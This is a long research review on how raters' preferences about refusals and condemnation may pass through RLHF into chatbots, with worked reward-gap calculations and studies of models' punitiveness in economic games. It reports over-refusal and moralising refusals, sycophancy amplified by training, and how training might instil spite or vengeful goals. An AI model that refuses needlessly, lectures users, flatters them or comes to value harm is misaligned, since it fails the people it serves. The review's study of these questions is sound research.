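| Dataset | What distinguishes the answer | Change in its win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Gives apologies, refusals or pleasantries instead of substance | −3 points |
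| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points |

Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that models had correctly declined toxic requests, but voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe alternative. Paid workers in HH-RLHF preferred refusals of dangerous requests, but not refusals in general. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, likewise found that whether an answer refused barely predicted which answer raters preferred in HH-RLHF, while more toxic answers lost more often.

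Other work confirms that LMArena's voters dislike refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used a classifier to separate kinds of refusal in nearly 50,000 of the site's comparisons. According to the summary of this study in *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), refusing on ethical grounds cut an answer's win rate from 36 to 8 per cent.

LMArena's volunteer voters rarely approve when a model refuses a nasty request, and they are more lenient than paid workers, whom an employer can trace. We would expect the opposite if anonymity released a general wish to punish. But Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, note that people on LMArena judge answers to their own prompts. Their votes are therefore poor evidence of how they would judge a stranger who asked for the same thing.

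Frustration is a simpler explanation than leniency, since people seem to dislike getting no answer, whatever they think of the request. Kireyev studied chat logs in which the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered nearly identical prompts, largely by chance. In 7 of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal made users between 3 and 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the AI had made up.

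LMArena and HH-RLHF differ in almost everything besides anonymity, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. LMArena's voters choose to visit the site and ask whatever they like. The HH-RLHF workers were paid and given instructions, on a project meant to make a model harmless as well as helpful. They compared answers from early Anthropic models, while LMArena's voters saw models from many companies, some three years newer. The two headline figures also measure different things, since the 31 points concern refusals of any kind and the 14 points concern only violent or illegal requests.

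### What a reward model learns from the votes

Movva and colleagues also tested whether the dislike of refusals passes into a reward model. They trained one on the LMArena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the best answer the highest score. On the safety questions it did so 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The model had learned to prefer unsafe answers, even on prompts that no LMArena voter had judged.

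The researchers then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and retrained the model. Its safety accuracy rose 37 percentage points to 46.2 per cent, with no measurable loss in other areas such as mathematics and instruction following. The two LMArena releases they drew on contain about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small, well-chosen share of the labels had a large influence.

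The result supports the fourth link in the chain, that a reward model can learn raters' tendency as a general preference, although the tendency here was permissive. A reward model could presumably learn a preference for condemnation the same way, if raters' preference were as strong and enough pairs contrasted a response that condemned with one that didn't. The experiment tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave.

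Reversing the labels also overruled the voters, who had chosen wrongly by the benchmark's standard but not by their own. Relabelling answers that condemn people would create the same conflict between a developer's standard and the raters'.

### Refusing without condemning

When models refuse a request, they often condemn it too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified how they refused. About 70 per cent of the refusals gave an ethical reason, which implies that the user had asked for something wrong, and 23 per cent gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92 per cent of its refusals, while the same share of GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason.

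Votes on refusals are ambiguous because a refusal on ethical grounds can both withhold an answer and imply criticism. A voter who rejects one may resent either or both. A paid worker who prefers such a refusal out of caution could help make a model preachy without wanting to condemn anyone.

To separate the two, a dataset needs pairs that differ in condemnation and in little else. Movva and colleagues call the traits that vary between answers a dataset's "measurable preferences". None of the features they report isolates blaming, lecturing or recommending a penalty, and the nearest ones give conflicting results:

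- In PKU-SafeRLHF, strongly evaluative and emotional language about the user's behaviour or situation raised an answer's win rate by 2 points. Eleven of the dataset's 16 features had larger effects and only seven were statistically significant, so this one probably can't be told apart from chance.
- In HH-RLHF, answers that avoided expressing emotions or moral judgements did 5 points worse. This is the only hint that paid workers like moral judgement, but the feature would also count sympathy.
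- In PRISM, answers that avoided moral or political judgements and controversial topics did 8 points better.

Another comparison used a language model to look for the same traits across datasets. A critical stance that emphasized harms and negative consequences helped comments win on Reddit, where most people use pseudonyms, but hurt answers in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to cover diverse values. This is weak evidence that pseudonymous voters are punitive, because the trait would include criticism of a plan or product as well as criticism of a person.

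The method summarizes a whole dataset in 32 features, so it could also have missed condemnation that appears in only a few hundred pairs. A researcher could instead pick out the conversations about wrongdoing and have a model score each answer for blame. That would show whether existing datasets contain enough suitable pairs.

An experiment provides better evidence than any of the datasets. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and colleagues took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They selected replies that said the asker was in the wrong, some written by people and some by AI, and had a language model rewrite each one to acknowledge the asker's point of view without changing the verdict. Two hundred people recruited through Prolific then compared the versions.

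Participants rated the gentler versions of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. The difference was slightly larger, at 1.66 points, among those who thought the asker was in the wrong, so even they showed no desire to see wrongdoers scolded. The gentler versions of AI replies gained only 0.13 points, partly because the originals were already much milder.

The harsh human comments had reached the top of the Reddit discussion, but Reddit's voters didn't necessarily want harshness, because they couldn't vote for the gentler rewrites. Isley and colleagues left out sensitive subjects such as abuse, and raters may have preferred the rewrites only because they were better written. The finding may not hold for serious crimes, or for a choice between a light and a heavy penalty. For everyday wrongs, though, it suggests that many anonymous paid raters would choose the measured reply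 to the charger thief.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people evaluate answers to potentially harmful questions, and varied whether the user meant harm. Someone who wants to punish bad intentions should find a flat refusal more appropriate for a malicious user than for a curious one. The way the model responded accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in judgements of what was ethically appropriate, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04 per cent. But participants chose topics and chatted through the study's interface, so they may have thought like users rather than outside judges.

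### Individual habits and demographic groups

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (June 2026) suggests that a company that recruited a particular mix of ages or nationalities to get milder or more representative ratings would learn little about how any one person judges. In this project, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States chatted with pairs of unnamed models about subjects they chose themselves. They compared the models on task performance, communication, interaction and trust, then picked an overall winner.

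Prolific reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1 per cent of the variation in how individuals judge. This figure is based partly on how much people wrote in optional comments, a rough measure of judgement. But the association between demographic group and judging style was also very weak, at about 0.05 on a scale from zero to one.

Judging style here means how a person's separate ratings fit together. In about 42 per cent of decisive votes, nearly all the ratings favoured the same model. In 41 per cent, only some of the ratings mattered, and in 17 per cent, the rater chose a model despite rating it worse on at least one measure. People who judged in one of these ways once were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to do so again, even with different models and topics.

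This shows that raters bring stable habits to the task, but Prolific did not measure how harshly people judged wrongdoing, so we can't tell whether severity is one of those habits. Prolific sells access to raters and plans to test its participants' psychology, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need to know more about raters than their demographics.

Group differences can still matter when a developer pools thousands of votes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), an earlier analysis from the same project, found that age was the main demographic source of disagreement and that a model's rank could change substantially between age groups. Prolific explains that a slight leaning in each person, averaged over a large group, is enough to move a model several places. A mild punitive leaning could therefore be almost undetectable in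 individual raters and still affect a reward model trained on their combined choices.

The only such bias that Prolific measured favours indulgent answers. When the same two models were compared, an answer's odds of winning were about 12 per cent higher for each standard deviation by which it was more sycophantic than the other. The figure was 33 per cent without adjusting for differences between models, so a developer who simply pools the votes would overestimate people's taste for flattery. Participants were again judging their own conversations, so the flattery was aimed at them.

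### Raters' values, countries and labels of harm

Personal differences seem to matter more when people judge harm than when they choose a favourite chatbot. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people rated how harmful prompts were and completed measures of their values and personality. Demographic traits, empathy, concern for others, and attachment to authority and tradition all helped predict the ratings. Combinations of traits mattered too, so two people of the same age or politics could differ predictably because of their values.

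This is compatible with Prolific's 1 per cent, because a trait can reliably predict ratings while explaining little of their variation. Judging harm also draws on moral values more directly than comparing two models' help with a recipe does. Finally, Prolific's sample covers only two countries, while some of the widest gaps in the punishment games were between societies that differ from each other much more than those two do.

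Movva and colleagues found that raters in the Community Alignment data also differed by country in how much they favoured traditional, cautious choices that respect authority. Raters with different politics disagreed about spiritual reflections and environmental advice. None of the significant group differences concerned blame or punishment, and the preference that varied most between individuals was for paragraphs over bulleted lists.

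*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) analysed more than 7,500 PRISM conversations and found that people who wrote more toxic prompts gave higher scores to toxic answers. These people may enjoy hostility, or they may have asked for something like an insulting joke and been pleased to get it. If the first explanation is right, a few angry users could teach a model to be harsh in the conversations where harshness would do the most damage.

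Some researchers have collected data that could link punitive labels to personality. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) describes a set of labelled Instagram comments whose annotators completed tests of moral values, support for social hierarchy, and "dark" traits such as narcissism. It leaves the effect of these traits on the labels to future work.

Even a strong link would be evidence about perceptions of harm, not about punishment. A person can find a message very harmful and still want the model to answer its author kindly. Balagopalan's experiments similarly showed that people can report that a forbidden feature is present without judging that anyone has broken a rule.

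### Why choices don't reveal motives

Votes show which answer raters preferred but not why. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. Movva and colleagues read the answers and judged that the likely reason was that sustainability had nothing to do with the questions, as when someone asked what to wear to a formal event. Indifference to the environment seems less likely, since three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. An answer that condemns something could also lose because the condemnation is irrelevant to the question.

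Asking raters for their reasons helps somewhat. In a sample of 5,000 Community Alignment choices with written explanations, 60 per cent of the explanations mentioned at least one feature that Movva's method found in the pair, compared with 33 per cent for features picked at random. But raters may leave out motives they are unaware of or would rather not admit, and few would write that they wanted to see someone suffer.

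Having an AI infer raters' reasons is riskier. Prolific asked a language model to explain raters' choices, turned its explanations into measurable traits, and scored the conversations again without revealing the winners. Adding these traits made predictions slightly worse. A model asked why a rater chose the condemning reply might likewise convincingly but wrongly attribute the choice to moral outrage.

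The effect of anonymity is even harder to estimate from existing data. None of these datasets records the same people rating the same answers both with and without their names attached. Adjusting for age, country or topic can't replace that comparison, because people who volunteer anonymously may differ in unmeasured ways from those who accept traceable paid work.

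## Formal analysis of how a punitive tendency passes through training

Existing datasets can't show whether raters have a punitive tendency, but mathematics can show how one would affect a chatbot. When a developer trains on comparisons, raters' harshness has no effect if it applies equally to every answer, but a slight preference for condemning answers can make the chatbot condemn people much more often than it did before.

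### Why general severity cancels out

For two answers with scores r_A and r_B, the Bradley–Terry formula is:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and rises towards 100 per cent as A's score increases relative to the other.

Suppose a rater values the measured reply to the charger thief at 2 and the condemning reply at 1.5. The difference is 0.5, so the rater picks the measured reply about 62 per cent of the time. A severe rater who takes three points off everything values the replies at −1 and −1.5. The difference is still 0.5, so this rater picks the measured reply just as often. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities.

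A rater's taste for condemnation cancels out only when both answers condemn the user equally. If a rater adds one point to any answer that condemns the user, the condemning reply rises from 1.5 to 2.5 while the measured reply stays at 2, so the condemning reply now wins 62 per cent of the time. A reward model can therefore learn this taste only from pairs in which one answer condemns more than the other.

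General severity can matter when raters score answers one at a time. Suppose two raters agree that the measured reply deserves 7 out of 10 and the condemning reply 5, but one of them takes three points off everything. If the severe rater scores only the measured reply and the other rater scores only the condemning reply, the measured reply gets 4 and the condemning reply gets 5. A model trained on these scores would learn to prefer the condemning reply, although both raters think it is worse.

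This happens because the severe rater scored only one of the two replies. If that rater had scored both, the scores would have been 4 and 2, and the measured reply would still lead by two points. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the chatbot that ideal training would produce. If a developer assigns raters to answers at random, uneven severity also mostly averages out over many ratings.

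Fixed cut-offs are a bigger problem. If a developer keeps only answers that score at least 6, it discards a good reply that the severe rater scored 4. If severe raters handle most prompts about crime, the developer could lose many restrained replies on that subject. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks work like a cut-off that each user sets privately. Lambert describes methods that train models directly on such single judgements.

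The strength of a preference can also affect training. For Llama 2, Meta trained the reward model to score two answers further apart when raters had done so. A rater's general severity still cancels out under this method, but a rater who scores two answers 5 and 1 out of outrage has more influence than a calmer rater who scores them 4 and 3. Meta dropped the method for Llama 3 after its benefits shrank.

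### How a small preference grows

Suppose that raters compare condemning and measured replies that are otherwise equally good. Seventy per cent of the raters are fairly lenient and choose the condemning reply 40 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent are severe and choose it 90 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but they let us trace how the raters' preferences affect the chatbot.

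The developer pools all the choices. The lenient raters contribute 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the severe raters 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the condemning reply wins 55 per cent of comparisons.

To predict that raters prefer the condemning reply 55 per cent of the time, the reward model must score it about 0.20 higher than the measured one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55 / 0.45).

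Next, the developer trains the chatbot to earn more reward. Without any restraint on this training, the highest-scoring chatbot would condemn the thief every time, because the condemning reply always scores slightly higher. It would earn no extra reward for matching the raters' 55 per cent.

Developers normally restrain this process with a penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities of giving various answers have moved. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still used this penalty in 2026. Rafailov and colleagues give the formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty, which for two kinds of reply becomes:

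new odds = starting odds × exp(reward gap / penalty strength)

With a penalty strength of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of condemnation by exp(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7.4. If the starting model condemned the thief in 20 per cent of its replies, its odds of doing so were 20 to 80, or 0.25. Training raises those odds to about 1.85, so the trained chatbot condemns the thief about 65 per cent of the time.

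A stronger penalty keeps the chatbot closer to where it started. The table also shows a starting model that rarely condemns anyone.

| Penalty strength | Odds of condemnation multiplied by | Share after training, from 20% | Share after training, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 41% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% | 1.2% |

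A developer can't simply choose a very strong penalty, because it also limits every other change the ratings would produce, including improvements in accuracy and clarity. The starting model matters as much as the penalty. If the people who wrote the example answers rarely condemned anyone, the same ratings would do much less damage.

The same process can remove condemnation. If the developer had hired only the lenient raters, the condemning reply would have won 40 per cent of comparisons and received 0.41 less reward than the measured one. At a penalty strength of 0.1, its share would have fallen from 20 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. In this example, including the severe 30 per cent of raters changes the chatbot from almost never condemning the thief to usually doing so.

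The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the ratings perfectly, that training reaches the ideal trade-off, and that the replies differ only in condemnation. If the measured reply were also clearer and earned an extra 0.20 for that, the two effects would cancel and the share would stay at 20 per cent. Using DPO, which skips the reward model, wouldn't avoid the problem, because Rafailov and colleagues designed it to aim for the same trade-off.

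### What the pooled rate hides

A developer who sees only that the condemning reply won 55 per cent of comparisons can't tell why. The 70/30 split would produce this figure, but so would a group in which every rater chose the condemning reply 55 per cent of the time. The reward model would be the same in both cases, although one group has a severe minority and the other has a slight shared bias.

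If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, the average strength of preference, measured as a score gap, is 0.20 in the uniform group and about 0.38 in the divided one, because the severe raters' preference is so strong. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) explains that a single Bradley–Terry fit treats differences between people as noise around a ranking they all share. It cites a proof that nobody can recover the average strength of preference when each person makes only one comparison.

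With more than two possible answers, the fit favours the answer that would win most often against a randomly chosen alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) compares this to the Borda count, a voting rule that rewards broad acceptability over intense support. A reply that only a minority of severe raters love would therefore tend to lose to one that nearly everyone finds acceptable, though other ways of combining votes can give that minority more or less influence. A mildly condemning reply that most raters are willing to choose is a greater danger than a severe one that few support.

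### When raters' circumstances push them the same way

The same rater may judge differently on different days. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, analyse what happens if stressful or distressing work changes what raters prefer. They present this effect as a hypothesis and have no rater data to test it.

The model starts with the probability that a rater would choose an answer under ordinary conditions. A fraction f of ratings comes from people in an altered state, which shifts that probability by an amount δ, so the pooled probability moves by f × δ. If the altered state makes some raters harsher and others equally milder, the average of δ is zero, and the effect fades as the developer collects more ratings. If it usually pushes in one direction, more ratings will only make the estimate of the shifted preference more precise.

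In one of their examples, a fifth of ratings come from people in an altered state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. An even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward gap grows from zero to 0.12. At a penalty strength of 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds of that kind of answer by about 3.3. If the answers were condemning, a starting share of 20 per cent would rise to 45 per cent.

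Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish this shift from correlation between raters. The shift remains even if every rater works independently. Correlation makes it harder to measure, because raters who share an employer, a region and a stream of upsetting material provide less independent information. In their illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation among RLHF raters.

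Developers might not notice such a shift. They usually test a reward model by checking whether it predicts ratings held back from training, but those ratings come from the same people under the same conditions. A reward model that had learned to prefer condemnation would pass because it agreed with the raters.

Most of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's evidence for changes in raters' state comes from content moderators, who have worked under heavy strain while viewing violent and abusive material. Moderators might carry that strain into preference rating if they switch between the two jobs, or raters might meet distressing material in the prompts. Public evidence doesn't show how often either happens. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time once researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and instructions.

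More importantly for punitiveness, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that distressed raters will favour warmer answers, ones that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and are slow to offer advice. If they are right, raters' distress would make chatbots more soothing. Experiments on anger that carries over into unrelated judgements suggest the opposite, but they involved punishment decisions, not ratings of AI answers.

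The model also applies to anonymity, but the fraction f would be close to one, because nearly all raters are anonymous to the public and to the people they judge, whereas only some are distressed at any time. Anonymity would therefore need to shift each rater's choices by only three percentage points to have the effect in the example. The laboratory experiments leave the direction of the shift uncertain, and a shift of the same size towards leniency would reduce condemnation.

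### What research on flattery adds

Researchers have examined this kind of amplification most closely for flattery. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied why training on preferences can make a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They proved that a behaviour becomes more common when the starting model's answers that show it receive more weight in training, on average, than its answers that don't. Training gives more weight to answers with higher rewards. When training changes the model only slightly, the behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average reward than those that don't.

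One type of reply can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine-tenths of a model's condemning replies are stern and beat the measured reply 60 per cent of the time, while the remaining tenth are cruel and win only 1 per cent of the time. Condemning replies then win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average reward is about 0.09 below the measured reply's because the cruel ones lose so heavily.

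Very gentle training would then make condemnation slightly rarer. Stronger training would make it more common, because it would nearly eliminate the cruel replies and make the stern ones much more frequent. A developer who tested the chatbot early in training might wrongly conclude that the ratings had made it more lenient.

Shapira and colleagues also tested the theory on real reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score.

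The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. On prompts where agreement had the higher average score, choosing from more answers made the chatbot agree with false beliefs more often. On the other prompts, it made the chatbot more truthful. The reward gap correctly predicted the direction of the change, which is good evidence that training amplifies what a reward model scores highly. But the experiment started with finished reward models, so it doesn't show that raters caused the gap.

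The comparison between flattery and condemnation has limits. Shapira and colleagues could identify errors because their questions had correct answers, but there is no reference answer for how harshly a chatbot should speak to a thief. Flattery also depends on what the user believes. A flattering chatbot would probably avoid condemning a user who makes excuses for a theft, but it might condemn a flatmate whom another user accuses of stealing. It could also agree with a remorseful user who says they are a terrible person. A model can therefore learn to condemn people from raters who prefer agreement, even if those raters have no wish to punish.

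Because of this difference, a remedy for flattery could make punitiveness worse. Shapira and colleagues suspect that flattery is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people like answers that match their own beliefs. Hiring separate raters might reduce flattery, but it would also replace people who have a reason to spare themselves with strangers who have no such reason to spare them.

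The researchers also work out the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing flattery, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the 70/30 example, subtracting 0.20 from the reward of every condemning reply would keep condemnation at 20 per cent. The developer would need software that reliably recognizes condemnation, and training tends to exploit such software's mistakes. A chatbot might learn to express contempt through sarcasm that the software misses. At best, the correction would hold condemnation at the starting model's level, which may already be too high.

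### From condemning text to a wish to harm

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers how an AI system could come to want bad things to happen to people. A chatbot can write condemning replies without wanting this. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how powerful AI might cause suffering on a vast scale, and their main concern is destructive conflict involving future AI systems.

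They define spite as a motivation, at least in some circumstances, to frustrate others' desires as an end in itself. Vengefulness is a form of spite in which an agent values harm to those who seem to have wronged it or broken a norm. An agent that punishes only to prevent further wrongdoing is not vengeful in this sense, even if it imposes the same penalty.

Macé and colleagues suggest several ways training could produce spite. Competition could reward a system for harming its rivals, or a reputation for spite could make others give in to its demands. A system could also learn spite by imitating someone who often retaliates without gaining anything, because a spiteful goal would predict that person's actions well. The researchers extend this argument to systems that learn from human raters' preferences, since raters may prefer answers consistent with spite.

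To show that people's choices could point towards vengefulness, the analysis draws on Joshua Jackson and colleagues' 2019 review of research on revenge. When people set a penalty, they focus more on whether it matches the wrong than on whether it will prevent future harm. They also take revenge in economic games on partners they will never meet again. When asked why, people often mention deterrence, but they may think of that justification afterwards.

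These findings make deterrence a poor explanation of many punishments, but vengefulness is not the only alternative. Someone who matches a penalty to a wrong may believe that punishment should be proportionate, which limits punishment as well as requiring it. The experiments in which people taught simulated learners also suggest that some people punish to communicate that an action was wrong. A system that inferred from these choices that people want to cause harm could be mistaken.

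A model could learn three quite different things from raters who prefer condemning replies, and each needs more assumptions than the one before it.

The simplest punitive tendency a model can learn is to write condemning text. For a model to end up with this tendency, the ratings must include enough pairs in which one response condemns more than the other, the reward model must learn to prefer the more condemning response, and later training must not reverse that preference. A chatbot that had learned only this tendency might call someone who stole a charger worthless and still suggest a modest fine if a magistrate asked for advice.

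A model could also learn a rule about what penalties people deserve and apply it to cases unlike any in its training. It could learn such a rule only if the ratings depended on how serious the wrong was and how heavy a penalty each answer recommended. The condemning reply to the thief has an insulting tone and recommends a severe penalty, so a reward model can separate the two only if it is also trained on pairs of replies with the same tone but different penalties.

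Even then, a rule based on desert could look much like one based on deterrence. The two recommend different fines when the chance of catching the thief changes but the theft stays the same. For instance, if shops catch one thief in two instead of one in twenty, the smallest fine that deters theft of the charger falls from 240 dollars to 24. A model that follows the deterrence rule should then recommend a much smaller fine, while one that follows only the desert rule should not change its recommendation. Few ordinary ratings are likely to include such a comparison.

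A model that valued harm to wrongdoers for its own sake would need a lasting goal that guided its actions even when nobody had asked it to condemn anyone. Ratings alone do not favor such a goal, because a model that merely writes condemning text can get the same reward. The goal would have to come from the way the model generalizes and then persist through the rest of training. Macé and colleagues say it is very unclear how training shapes the goals of a system that developers have failed to align. If early habits develop into lasting goals, developers would have to predict both the habits and the resulting goals.

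More recent work suggests how a habit of writing condemning replies could become a broader disposition. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes such characters as bundles of traits that tend to occur together, and lists punitiveness and sadism among the traits to study. If raters reward condemning replies, the chatbot could come to resemble the sort of person who writes them and acquire that person's other traits.

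That person could be a vindictive bully or a strict judge who takes no pleasure in passing sentence. The idea makes it more plausible that training on condemnation would affect behaviour elsewhere, but it doesn't show that such training would make a model value harm.

Macé and colleagues suggest filtering out human feedback that could encourage spite, but they also want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour when this serves a purpose. A developer would therefore need to know why a model punishes. The developer could test this by offering the model a choice between jailing a thief and a harmless measure, such as a locked display case, that would prevent the next theft equally well. A model that punishes only to prevent theft would have no reason to prefer jail.

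## Tests of how punitive trained models are

Many language models punish and condemn more harshly than people do when researchers test them with games or rating scales. In conversation with users, models often seem milder. Both patterns vary widely between models, and none of the studies below traces either one to raters.

### Punishing an unfair split

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 1,017 people and 4,068 simulated agents the observer's role in a third-party punishment game. Each agent was GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1 with a prompt that gave it a persona.

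In each round, one player had divided 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could either accept the division or reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up a required number of points, which varied from 0 to 9. Observers also rated their feelings after seeing the division and again after choosing.

People punished more often as the division became more unequal, and less often as the price rose. All four models punished more often than people. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. Odds ratios can make a gap look larger than it is in percentages. If people punished half the time, odds 12 times as high would mean punishing about 92 per cent of the time.

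The models were also nearly as likely to punish a divider who kept one point more than a fair share as one who kept five more. Their punishment rate jumped when the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed about as high up to 20:10. The only available penalty was taking everything, so observers could punish in proportion only by sparing dividers who had been slightly unfair. People did this more than the models did.

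The price of punishing influenced the models less than it influenced people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more as the price rose. This is weak evidence that the models were strongly inclined to punish, because the points they spent are worth nothing to them.

After an unfair split, all four models reported more negative feelings than people did. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second study, with 4,068 agents and 142 people, to test whether asking about feelings affected the decision. Both people and models punished more when they rated their feelings first, and this effect was larger in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people. People also punished more after rating their feelings than after solving a maths problem on the same response grid, so the effect did not come merely from having to answer a question.

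This can happen even if the models have no emotions. A prompt that asks for a feeling makes a model more likely to write about outrage, and a decision to punish fits that text.

The second study also casts doubt on part of the first, in which every observer had rated their feelings. On the scale used in the analysis (the logarithm of the odds), GPT-3.5 had been 3.55 harsher than people, but the emotion question raised its punishment by 4.46 more than people's. Without the question, GPT-3.5 might not have been harsher than people, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate analyses. DeepSeek-R1 probably would have been, since it had been 3.80 harsher and the question raised its punishment by only 1.03 more than people's. For o3-mini, the question made no more difference than it did for people.

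The number of agents makes the study look more general than it is. It tested four models, and responses from a thousand personas given to the same model aren't independent. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details hardly improved its predictions of what that participant did.

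All four models are now old. The 2026 studies of related games used different models and rules, so they are not direct replications, but they show how far the result might generalize.

### Public goods and ultimatum games

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve small, publicly downloadable models in several classic experiments. In one, four copies of a model played ten rounds of a public goods game with punishment, much like the one students played in 16 cities.

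The typical model bought punishment in 97 per cent of its runs, though two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished anyone. In the human experiment that Bin Tareaf used for comparison, the option to punish raised contributions. Among the nine models that allowed a comparison, the option lowered final contributions in four, by as much as 53 per cent of what each player could give. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment.

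Punishment can fail in this way if it falls on the wrong players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested the Qwen 2.5 family in a similar game. The models punished members who had contributed to the common pool, and the option to punish did not increase cooperation.

Among people, antisocial punishment seems to come from rivalry or revenge, but in a small model it may simply come from failing to follow the game. When Teo told one of the smaller models what the others would give on average, it contributed only 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more for each extra token from them, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for people who match others' generosity. A model whose contributions depend so little on what others give may not be punishing anyone for being generous.

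Models' responses to unfair offers in the ultimatum game vary just as widely. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models for the lowest share of a sum, ranging from $10 to $10,000, that they would accept or advise a user to accept.

| Model | Lowest acceptable share, on average |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 11.8% |
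| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled version | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 36.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% |

GPT-5 mini would accept about two cents out of $10, so it would almost never punish a greedy proposer. Mistral would on average turn down $4.60. A single model's behavior could also vary widely around its average. Llama 3.2 generally rejected offers below half, but it accepted far less when it was playing for itself against another AI.

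Bin Tareaf made models actual offers and found similar extremes. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points out of 100. Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 rejected nearly everything, although the offers went up to an even split. Rejecting an even split can't be punishment for unfairness, so a high rejection rate alone isn't enough to show that a model is punitive.

These results rule out a general claim that language models enforce fairness harshly. They also make it risky to assume that the four models in Liu's experiment are representative. Bin Tareaf likewise concludes that, in studies of this kind, a result from one model is not evidence about language models in general.

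### Judging other people's conduct

Most chatbots never play these games, but users often ask them whether somebody did wrong. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The descriptions were based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

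On average, models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans surveyed did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. For example, they would probably judge a student who copies exam answers more harshly than the average American would, and a girl who takes her father's car after curfew more leniently. A company's larger and more capable models generally differed more from the survey than its other models did. Most models gave ratings near zero to people who only broke a social convention, such as by refusing to replace a rotary phone, so they were not condemning every behavior they were shown.

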